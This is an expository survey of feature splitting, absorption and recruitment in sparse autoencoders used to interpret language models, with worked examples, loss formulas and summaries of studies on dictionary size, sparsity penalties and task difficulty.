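# Feature splitting in language models: whether general features give way to specialised ones on harder tasks, and whether a stable set of features exists

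## Features, sparse autoencoders and what it means for a feature to split

Researchers usually break a language model's internal activity into parts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites each internal state of the model as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the dictionary's size, which affects what the entries respond to. A smaller dictionary may contain one entry that responds to every punctuation mark, while a larger one for the same model may instead have separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration of the method at the AI company Anthropic, named this pattern feature splitting.

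Researchers care about feature splitting because they want to use a sparse autoencoder's features as a list of the model's parts. With a good list, an engineer could watch for a particular concept while the model runs, or change the model's behaviour by turning one feature up or down. The list is harder to trust if it changes with a setting of the autoencoder.

### Activations, directions and superposition

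A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations. The list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the layer they examined had 512 artificial neurons, so each list had 512 numbers, one per neuron.

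The obvious plan is to read the neurons one at a time, and it mostly fails. One neuron in a small language model that Bricken and colleagues discuss responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked with directions instead. On their account a feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and the model represents it by adding an arrow in a particular direction to the activation vector. When several features are present, their arrows add up:

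activation = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here each w is the direction of one feature, and each x measures how strongly that feature is present. The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, which seemed too loose, or only properties humans can understand, which would exclude anything a model had discovered and people had not. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, but warned against committing to this definition early. It assumes that large enough networks would devote neurons to the same features, and whether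 such a shared set exists is part of the dispute over splitting.

A 512-dimensional space can contain at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another. If the directions need only be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Superposition causes interference, because a readout of one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

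In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, storing two features in a single number. Feature A adds 1 to the number when present, and feature B subtracts 1. A positive result means A, a negative result means B, and zero means neither. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each occurs independently on 5 per cent of inputs, that happens on one input in 400. The readout needs a threshold that treats positive and negative values separately. A linear readout, which can only scale and shift the number, recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

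Trained networks arrive at similar arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, with arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) ran the same kind of model with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them present at a time. It represented more features than it had dimensions at every width they report. But narrow versions left many features with almost no arrow, and the width at which every feature had one grew roughly in line with the number present at once. These are toy models, and Elhage and colleagues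 thought it very unclear how much of their results would carry over to real networks. But if language models do anything similar, their features outnumber their neurons, and nobody can find the features by examining neurons one by one.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE looks for more directions than the space has dimensions. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer list of numbers, z. In notation close to that of Shi and colleagues:

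z = ReLU(Ux + b)

U is a matrix of learned weights with one row for each entry in the dictionary, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each position in z is a latent. A latent is active on a token when its number is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from z:

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is one latent's direction, and c is a constant offset. The rebuilt vector x̂ is thus c plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by that latent's value. This sum has the same form as the sum of feature directions above, and researchers hope the two will match term by term.

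Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible over a very large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up all the numbers in z and multiplies the total by λ, a weight the researcher sets. Without the penalty, the SAE could use many latents for every token. SAE designers usually fix the columns of D at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty merely by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D.

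Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is only the reconstruction error. One advantage is that TopK doesn't shrink the values of active latents towards zero, as the penalty does even where a larger value would rebuild the vector better.

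The literature on splitting often refers to two settings, dictionary size and L0. Dictionary size is the number of latents in the SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. If latents were words, dictionary size would be the number of words in the dictionary, and L0 would be the number used in a typical sentence. With TopK, the researcher sets L0 directly as k, whereas with the penalty, the researcher has to tune λ to get the desired L0.

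Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512-neuron layer, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Shi and colleagues stress that the researcher picks the size of the dictionary, while the number of features in the model is unknown. These dictionary sizes are therefore not counts of the models' features. For the same reason, it helps to use "latent" for an entry in the SAE and "feature" for something in the model, although many papers, including that of Bricken and colleagues, use "feature" for both.

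A low training loss does not prove that latents correspond to features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary that uses exactly one latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible activation vector, but it would reveal no structure. Unlimited splitting would produce something like that dictionary, so narrower latents do not by themselves show that the model contains equally narrow features.

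### Splitting, absorption and recruitment

The punctuation example comes from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for punctuation. Its direction captures roughly what commas, full stops and question marks have in common, so the rebuilt vector preserves the fact that the token is a punctuation mark but loses much of the information about which one. A larger dictionary has room for a separate latent for each mark. Each of these three directions contains the shared punctuation part plus something specific to its mark, so reconstruction improves with still only one active latent per token. The larger dictionary then has no general punctuation latent, even though the model may still treat punctuation as a category and use it.

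Bricken and colleagues saw feature splitting with base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent specific to base64 text, the 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. Latents in one dictionary could also merge in the next larger one, so the splits did not form a clean family tree.

In absorption, by contrast, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower latent activates on them instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *A is for Absorption* and attribute the effect to the sparsity penalty. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, they found a latent that was active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent.

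Recruitment happens when existing latents become active on new inputs. The dictionary doesn't change, so no feature has split. For example, if a researcher runs a fixed SAE on English text and then on French, latents for French that were inactive on the English text will become active.

Chanin and colleagues looked for several latents sharing one human label inside a single dictionary, whereas Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes. Two studies can therefore both report "splitting" but have measured different things. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise a word's first letter from one latent, then from two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03. In one clear case, the letter L had one latent for words starting with a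 capital and another for words starting in lower case. They regarded this split as fairly harmless because both latents are easy to identify.

### Dictionary size, data variety and task difficulty

A researcher might claim that "more specialised features appeared" after enlarging the dictionary, widening the range of text, or making the task harder. These are different experiments, but people easily confuse them because a broader and harder subject does call for a bigger vocabulary in everyday life.

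Enlarging only the dictionary leaves the language model and the text unchanged. The base64 result comes from this kind of comparison, so it shows how a description of the model changes with the number of features in the dictionary. It cannot show that the model relies on narrower features for harder problems, because the difficulty of the text stayed the same.

Feature splitting depends on the variety of the training text, because an SAE can separate two properties only if they vary separately in that text. Suppose every legal document is in French and all the French is legal. If the model's features for "legal" and "French" always appear together and at the same relative strength, the activations contain only the sum of the two directions, and nothing in them allows a dictionary of any size to separate the two. If the text also includes French recipes and English contracts, a dictionary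 of the same size may learn two latents where it had learned one. More variety can also reduce splitting, since a fixed number of latents must then cover more subjects and may have fewer to spare for each.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of training text matters in practice. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people is receiving something. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences came close to a reference dictionary built by hand from the task's known attributes, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. However, the researchers put more effort into tuning the task-specific SAEs, which may explain part of the gap.

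A task can become harder while its subject matter stays almost the same. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) added five, then ten, plausible wrong answers to ten-option multiple-choice questions without changing the questions themselves. A dataset can also become more varied without becoming harder, for example by including simple sentences in twenty languages. Difficulty takes several forms, and Jin and colleagues used four: the grade of a mathematics problem, the number of wrong options, conflict between the prompt and what the model had learned in training, and the length of the text.

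In all four, Jin and colleagues found that the activation vector at the model's last layer became sparser as the task got harder, meaning that a larger share of its squared length sat in its biggest coordinates. This measure depends on the directions of the active features as well as their number, so the finding doesn't establish that harder problems use fewer, more specialised features. If a single active feature's direction lies along one coordinate, that coordinate holds all the squared length. If the direction instead spreads evenly over all the coordinates, the largest tenth of them, one of the groups whose share they measured, holds only a tenth of the squared length. Measured sparsity is much lower in the second case, although exactly one feature is active in both. The result looks solid for raw coordinates, but Jin and colleagues used no SAE, so it leaves open what happens to latents,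 including whether any of them split.

"Harder" can also refer to either the inputs given to a finished model or the problems used to train it. Jin and colleagues gave harder inputs to finished models, whose weights stayed fixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines the difficulty of training problems. The researchers sorted mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts, then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies on the easy, medium and hard groups. This method makes a model more likely to produce answers that pass an automatic check. Because training changes the model's weights, the same question might activate different latents before and after training.

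The researchers used one frozen SAE to compare the copies. They counted latents whose association with reasoning words grew under only one of the three kinds of training, and found 35 for the hard problems, 5 for the easy ones and 4 for the medium ones. Because the dictionary never changed, they observed recruitment of existing latents, which is not evidence that a general latent split into specialised ones.

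### Two questions and four views

The debate over feature splitting involves two questions. The first is whether specialist features replace general ones as tasks get harder. A general feature is active across many domains, while a specialist is active almost only in a single domain or kind of problem. Showing replacement requires evidence both that specialists appear and that general features fall away, and a study may well support only the former. The second question is whether a stable set of features exists, meaning one that SAEs of different sizes and from separate training runs would all learn. If it doesn't, any count of specialists depends partly on the dictionary used.

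Researchers have read splitting in four main ways:

- Splitting reveals finer features that the model really has, and a larger dictionary brings them into view.
- Splitting is a product of the sparsity penalty, which can favour narrow latents whether or not the model has features to match.
- No dictionary gives the one correct set of features, so the right size depends on what the dictionary is for.
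- The stable unit is a subspace or a curve made up of many directions, and different dictionaries cut it up in different places.

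## The view that splitting reveals finer features the model really has

Bricken and colleagues, who named feature splitting, conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, which they called the "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters with nearly the same direction, because the features in a cluster push the model towards similar predictions. On this view, a small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature in a cluster its own, so it learns one latent that covers roughly the whole cluster less precisely. A larger dictionary can separate the features that the smaller one merged.

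If Bricken and colleagues are right, dictionary size matters less than it seems to, because even a small dictionary gives a usable summary of the model. The conjecture would also explain some latents that otherwise look like mistakes. Their small dictionaries contained latents that were active on every occurrence of one token, such as the "P" that begins "pattern". Such a feature would be of little use in this layer, because the model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without it. In larger dictionaries, they found many latents for "P", each active in different contexts and with different effects on the output. They concluded that the single "P" latent had combined these.

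### Finer latents with different effects

Their model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only one layer. This made a latent's effects easy to measure. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, each latent raises or lowers each logit by an amount roughly proportional to its activation, so the researchers could calculate which tokens a latent makes more likely. The SAE is trained only to rebuild activations, so if two narrow latents also differ in their effects on the logits, that is separate evidence that the model uses the distinction.

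The base64 latents differ in this way. Of the three in the 4,096-latent dictionary, one was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Both made largely the same tokens more likely, but the digit latent raised the probability of further digits much less. This is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a token that holds a single digit isn't followed by another digit. The model had apparently learned this, but it wasn't visible in the 512-latent dictionary, which had only one base64 latent.

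The third latent puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its strongest examples contained stretches that decode into ordinary text characters, and none of the strongest examples for the other two latents did. The researchers were not looking for this distinction, and a list of concepts drawn up in advance would probably have missed it.

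The smallest dictionary also had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which favoured generic continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the 16,384-latent dictionary, narrower latents divided these uses of "the" by subject. The latent for machine learning favoured "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra and topology favoured "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory favoured "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

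These latents might reflect patterns in the text that would survive in the activations of any network. To check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. It learned many single-token latents, along with others that the researchers couldn't interpret, which were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code. Training had evidently given the original model's activations structure that the text alone does not supply. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activity correlated at 0.85 with that of the base64 letter latent. These checks support the view that the latents in general reflect something the model learned, but they give little reason to think that the 16,384-latent dictionary is closer to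 the truth than the 512-latent one.

Larger dictionaries preserve more of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, an SAE with 4,096 latents kept 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to prediction, and one with 131,072 kept 94.5 per cent. But any description improves with more entries, so the gain doesn't show that each new latent matches a feature.

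### San Francisco in three dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, which split into two in the middle dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the largest.

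The evidence for this split is that the narrower latents have directions close to the original one and respond to related but more specific things. This is weaker than the evidence for base64, where the latents also had different effects on the output. Still, narrow latents in Claude 3 Sonnet can have strong and specific effects. The largest dictionary had a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and holding it at ten times its highest normal value made the model identify itself as the bridge.

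Some narrow latents in a large dictionary have no parent in a smaller one. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, but none of the nearest latents in the smallest seemed related to earthquakes. Rarer concepts generally needed larger dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found.

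They also pointed out that a dictionary can capture a concept without having a latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. A larger dictionary might still add a latent for the city, which would look like a newly discovered feature even though the model could be representing the city by combining the two broader ones.

The stated sizes also exaggerate how much the number of usable latents grew. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 2 per cent in the smallest. The largest dictionary therefore had roughly 12 times as many working latents as the smallest, although its stated size was 32 times as large.

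### Matching latents across dictionary sizes

San Francisco and base64 are selected examples, and learning how typical they are requires matching the latents of whole dictionaries. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for text embeddings of the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. A text embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole document. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the latent in a smaller one with the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

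Some latents were recurrent, with near-copies in the other dictionaries. A latent for O-type stars, the hottest class of ordinary star, appeared in all three of the main astrophysics dictionaries, which had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. The cosine similarities between its copies were all above 0.98, and it never split. Other latents were novel. They were active on some of the same documents as their nearest neighbour but had a distinct meaning. For example, all three dictionaries had a latent for periodic signals, and the largest added one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a type of bright galactic core. The general latent remained alongside the new specialised one, whereas in the punctuation example the specialised latents replaced the general one.

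When O'Neill and colleagues allowed 16 active latents per document, more than 1,100 latents from the smallest dictionary had close matches (cosine similarity above 0.95) in both larger ones. That number fell sharply as they allowed more active latents. The three main dictionaries used 16, 32 and 64 active latents per document, so the new latent in the blazar example can't be attributed to dictionary size alone.

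The researchers also tested whether the splits were consistent across dictionary sizes. If they were, matching latents from the smallest dictionary to the middle one and then to the largest should lead to the same latents as matching the smallest to the largest directly. The two routes agreed perfectly for latents that recurred in all three dictionaries, but for most of the others the overlap ranged from 0 to 0.6, where 1 is complete agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each broad feature divides neatly into narrower ones, though the changing number of active latents may account for part of the mismatch.

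Another weakness of nearest-neighbour matching is that it always finds a match for a latent, even if the two are unrelated. For example, a latent for luminous blue variables, a class of unstable star, was the nearest match for one latent about Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe and another about Lyman-break galaxies. O'Neill and colleagues suspected that the only link was the similarity of the abbreviations LBV, LTB and LBG.

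Similar directions don't guarantee similar behaviour either. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved that latents from two dictionaries can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together in fixed proportion. Both can happen even when the dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly.

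Comparing activity instead of direction brings its own difficulty, which an idealised split from the same paper makes clear. Suppose a parent latent's activity divides among n children that share its direction and are never active together. If each child accounts for an equal share of the parent's squared activity, the similarity between the parent's activity and any one child's is

similarity = 1/√n

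With two children this is about 0.71, and with eleven it is about 0.30. A perfect elevenfold split would therefore look like eleven poor matches. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two latents only on the tokens where one of them was active, repeating this for the other, and keeping the higher result. In the idealised split, their measure gives 1 for any number of children. But *Tree SAE* (2026) criticises the measure for testing only whether the parent is active whenever the child is, and adds a condition on how the pair reconstructs the activations.

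### Real children and real parents

The general base64 latent may match a real feature even if the letter and digit latents do too. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on a finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent a category such as "dog" with one direction for whether the concept is present and a separate small subspace containing a point for each breed. A model that works this way represents both the general category and its specific members.

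*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses the base64 split to argue that a general latent can vanish from a large dictionary because dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". If so, the loss of the latent is not evidence that the model lacks the general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that when a punctuation latent splits, the missing general category may be the one that the model's behaviour depends on.

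The model may really have the finer features even if these arguments are right. The arguments count against the further claim that a broad latent is only an imprecise view of narrow ones, which is the claim that would justify preferring the largest dictionary.

### Two readings of a narrow latent

There are two ways to interpret a latent for "the" in physics text. Bricken and colleagues take the narrowest latents to be the true features, and think a small dictionary merges several of them into one. The other interpretation is that the model represents "the" and "physics" separately, as simpler features, and the SAE has given their combination its own latent. Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that the sparsity penalty may lead SAEs to learn common combinations in this way. Since the dictionary has limited room, some less common features might then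 get no latent.

Clusters of similar directions could consist of either true features or composites. True features would point in similar directions because they have similar effects, and composites because they share a component. For example, composites for "the" in physics and "the" in algebra would both contain a component for "the".

The different effects on the output could also come from combinations of features. If "the" favours nouns and an algebra context favours algebraic vocabulary, the two effects added together would favour "quotient" and "subgroup", just as the narrow latent did. The base64 digit latent could likewise combine one feature that favours base64 tokens with another that discourages a second digit after a single one. The experiments show that the model's predictions depend on these distinctions, but not that the model has a separate feature for each.

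Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their penalty might push the SAE too far towards sparsity. They still thought their reading was probably partly right, because a feature for a combination can affect the logits in ways that two separate features can't. In their model, the effects of separate features on the logits add up. Suppose "the" adds 1 to the logit for "field" and a physics context adds 2, so that together they add 3. To add 5 when both are present, without changing the separate effects, the model needs something that responds to the combination. If such sharper predictions improve the model's performance, training would favour a feature for "the" in physics.

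This suggests measuring the effects of "the" and of the physics context separately, adding them, and checking whether the narrow latent has any effect beyond that sum. A list of the tokens it favours can't show this, because it doesn't separate any extra effect from the sum. Another approach is to try to rebuild narrow latents from a few simpler ones, which has become part of the case against any single correct dictionary.

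### Whether the division ends

If a model has a set of true features, splitting must stop at some finest level. Bricken and colleagues did not find that level for base64. The number of base64 latents rose with each increase in dictionary size that they describe, and one of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts. They suggested that some features might be continuous families with no fixed number of members, which could explain why splitting continued. They acknowledged that there might then be no well-defined correct number of features.

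The training loss is a poor guide to how large a dictionary should be. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents. They conclude that researchers need to test causally whether split latents have distinct roles.

A commenter on Till's post considered a dictionary with a latent for every possible input direction, much like the infinite dictionary that Gao and colleagues imagined. The commenter doubted that an ordinary SAE could achieve perfect sparsity this way, because each latent would also activate for nearby directions, so many would be active at once. Further splitting might therefore eventually stop helping. But the point at which it stopped would depend on how the SAE's encoder works, and might not match the finest features in the model.

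Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for the parts of a small four-layer language model in its weights instead of its activations. They split the weights into pieces that add up to the original, with as few pieces as possible needed for any one input. Removing any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't need must not harm the output.

This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose a model has one mechanism for base64, and the method splits it into a letter piece and a digit piece. On a letter, the output must stay the same whether the digit piece is present or absent. The split fails this requirement because keeping both pieces doubles the effect if each produces all of it, and removing the digit piece halves the effect if each produces half.

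Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting with this method than with transcoders. Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activations. Some of the splits in activation-based dictionaries may therefore not correspond to separate computations in the model. Finer features could still exist, because a model may represent letters and digits differently but use the same weights to predict more base64 after either.

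## The view that splitting is produced by the sparsity penalty

The second view is that the pressure to keep few latents active can cause splits that don't correspond to separate computations in the model. A narrow latent can cover two features at once, so that one latent is active instead of two. Training favours this whether or not the model itself combines the two features.

### A parent feature and its children

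Suppose a model has a general feature for punctuation (the parent) and five specific ones (its children) for commas, full stops, question marks, colons and dashes. A text contains 100 punctuation marks, 20 of each kind, so the parent is present on 100 tokens and each child on 20. The six features have directions at right angles to one another, and each feature has strength 1 when present.

A dictionary with one latent per feature has six latents. Two are active on each token, which gives 200 activations across 100 tokens. Each activation has a value of 1, so the L1 sum, which the penalty multiplies by λ, is also 200.

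Another dictionary has only five latents, each pointing halfway between the parent and one child, and no separate punctuation latent. Each token now needs only one active latent. Each token's vector has length √2, and decoder columns usually have length one, so the latent's value must be √2, or about 1.41. Over 100 tokens, that makes 100 activations with a total L1 norm of about 141. Both dictionaries can rebuild all 100 vectors perfectly, so this one has the lower loss for any positive λ.

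With only one child, the comma, which occurs on 20 of the 100 tokens, separate latents need 120 activations. If a merged latent fires on the commas and the parent latent fires only on the other 80 tokens, the total falls to 100 and the L1 penalty falls from 120 to about 108. The parent latent then fails to fire on 20 of the 100 tokens where it should, which is called absorption.

| Features and dictionary | Entries | Activations | L1 cost | Parent latent active on |
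|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and five children, separate | 6 | 200 | 200 | 100 of 100 tokens |
| Parent and five children, merged | 5 | 100 | 141 | no parent latent |
| Parent and one child, separate | 2 | 120 | 120 | 100 of 100 tokens |
| Parent and one child, merged | 2 | 100 | 108 | 80 of 100 tokens |

The parent latent can be inactive on commas because the encoder and decoder have separate weights. Its encoder row can be the parent direction minus the comma direction, so the two contributions cancel on a comma. Its decoder column can still be the pure parent direction, so someone who looked only at that column would mistake the latent for a detector of all punctuation.

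The penalty explains only the loss of the general latent here, since the narrow features are real by assumption.

Chanin and colleagues proved a general version of the one-child case. They let absorption vary from none (δ = 0) to complete (δ = 1) and showed that reconstruction stays perfect throughout, while the sparsity cost is

cost = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Here p₁₁ is how often parent and child occur together, and p₁₀ is how often the parent occurs alone. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the absorbing latent's decoder column grow longer, which makes the reduction larger than it would be in most SAEs. With columns of length one, the penalty for a token that has both features is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it shows that the correct dictionary is unstable, but not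 that absorption is the best possible solution.

In small experiments, training does find the solution with the lower sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent latent stopped responding whenever the child was present. The SAE had one latent per feature, so absorption doesn't require an oversized dictionary. It doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When 5 per cent of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent latent still dropped to about two-thirds of its usual value whenever both were present. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), earlier toy studies generally agree that ordinary SAEs recover the features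 in favourable conditions and fail in these ways when the features form a hierarchy.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it can use only k latents at once, which creates a similar pressure. In the five-child example, only the merged dictionary can rebuild the vectors when k = 1, but both dictionaries can when k = 2. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a toy experiment with BatchTopK, a variant that applies the limit to the average over a batch of tokens. They set the limit at 2, slightly below the average of 2.14 features present in their data. This suggests that absorption depends partly on setting the limit too low.

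*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to SAEs applying the sparsity objective to each sample separately. The loss therefore does not require an SAE to represent punctuation the same way on a comma as on a full stop. The paper adds a term to the loss that encourages consistency across samples and reports much less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

### Independent features and the cost in bits

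The pressure for sparsity can also produce composite latents, which match no single feature of the model. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition. If a model represents "red" and "triangle" separately, an SAE can save an activation by adding a latent for "red triangle" and silencing the other two whenever it is active. (Researchers have tried to break such latents down again with meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on another SAE's decoder directions.)

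Composition lowers L0 even when the two features are unrelated. Suppose each occurs on 10 per cent of inputs, independently, so that both occur on 1 per cent. Two latents give an L0 of 0.20, and three give 0.19. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the dictionary by description length instead, meaning the number of bits needed to send someone the latents' values. If a latent is simply on or off, and is on with probability p, the average cost per input is its entropy:

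H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the example, the two separate latents take 2 × H(0.10), or about 0.94 bits, to describe. The three latents take 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01), or about 0.95 bits, so leaving the features separate gives a shorter description. If red and triangle instead occurred together on 5 per cent of inputs, the three latents would take about 0.86 bits, and adding the composite would shorten the description. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept this as a reasonable rule for when to split. But the rule concerns description length, and the model does not necessarily represent a frequent combination with its own feature.

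Description length helps less with a hierarchy. If the 100 punctuation marks are in a text of 1,000 tokens, and one child feature is present on 20 of them, separate latents take H(0.10) + H(0.02), or about 0.61 bits per token. The absorbing pair takes H(0.08) + H(0.02), or about 0.54, so description length also favours absorption here. This changes only if the code uses the hierarchy by leaving out the child whenever the parent is absent. The separate latents then also take about 0.54 bits, slightly less than the absorbing pair. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest tree-shaped dictionaries for this kind of coding.

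For real activations, the paper gives a rough upper limit of L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits per token, where B is the number of bits for each active latent's value and D is the dictionary size. An existing SAE for GPT-2, with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents, needs 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the activations directly. The paper gives 13,993 bits for the extreme case of a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text, but its formula gives about 2,006, apparently because B and log₂ D were multiplied instead of added. Both figures are higher than the ordinary SAE's, so description length rules out unlimited splitting.

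The researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits, and narrower, denser ones had latents for small fragments. The result is encouraging, but digits are much simpler than language. The method also requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) points out that it therefore can't select L0 for a dictionary of a given size.

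Sparsity doesn't always favour narrow latents. In the punctuation example only one child is present at a time. If k children are present together, one parent latent can be cheaper than k specific ones. Suppose each active latent costs λ, and leaving out a child adds a squared error of α². The parent alone costs λ + kα², and the k specific latents cost kλ. The two are equal at

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

*HiPACE* (2026) derives the same boundary for a model of parent and child features. Above it, the dictionary with the lower total loss keeps the general latent and omits the details. There is no such boundary with k = 1, so the specific latents always do better in the punctuation example. How strongly a penalty encourages splitting therefore depends on how the features occur together in the text.

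### Absorption in the first-letter task

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's true features to compare with the latents. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the first letter of a word, which has an indisputable label and forms a strict hierarchy with the word itself, since "short" always begins with S. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts containing several words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They examined hundreds of SAEs, mostly from Gemma Scope, a public collection with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

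For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activations and found the latent that best matched it. No SAE's latents did as well as the probes. The S latent that missed "short" had an F1 score of 0.81, which is fairly good but doesn't show which words the latent missed.

On "short", the model evidently used the S direction, and the "short" latent supplied it in place of the main latent. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as the main latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed only the S component from the latent's direction.

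To measure absorption in general, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the latents identified for that letter. They then estimated the effect of removing each active latent. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 logits larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

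Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate increased with dictionary size and sparsity, with no obvious pattern across layers. Bussmann and colleagues later followed the same approach and reported a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

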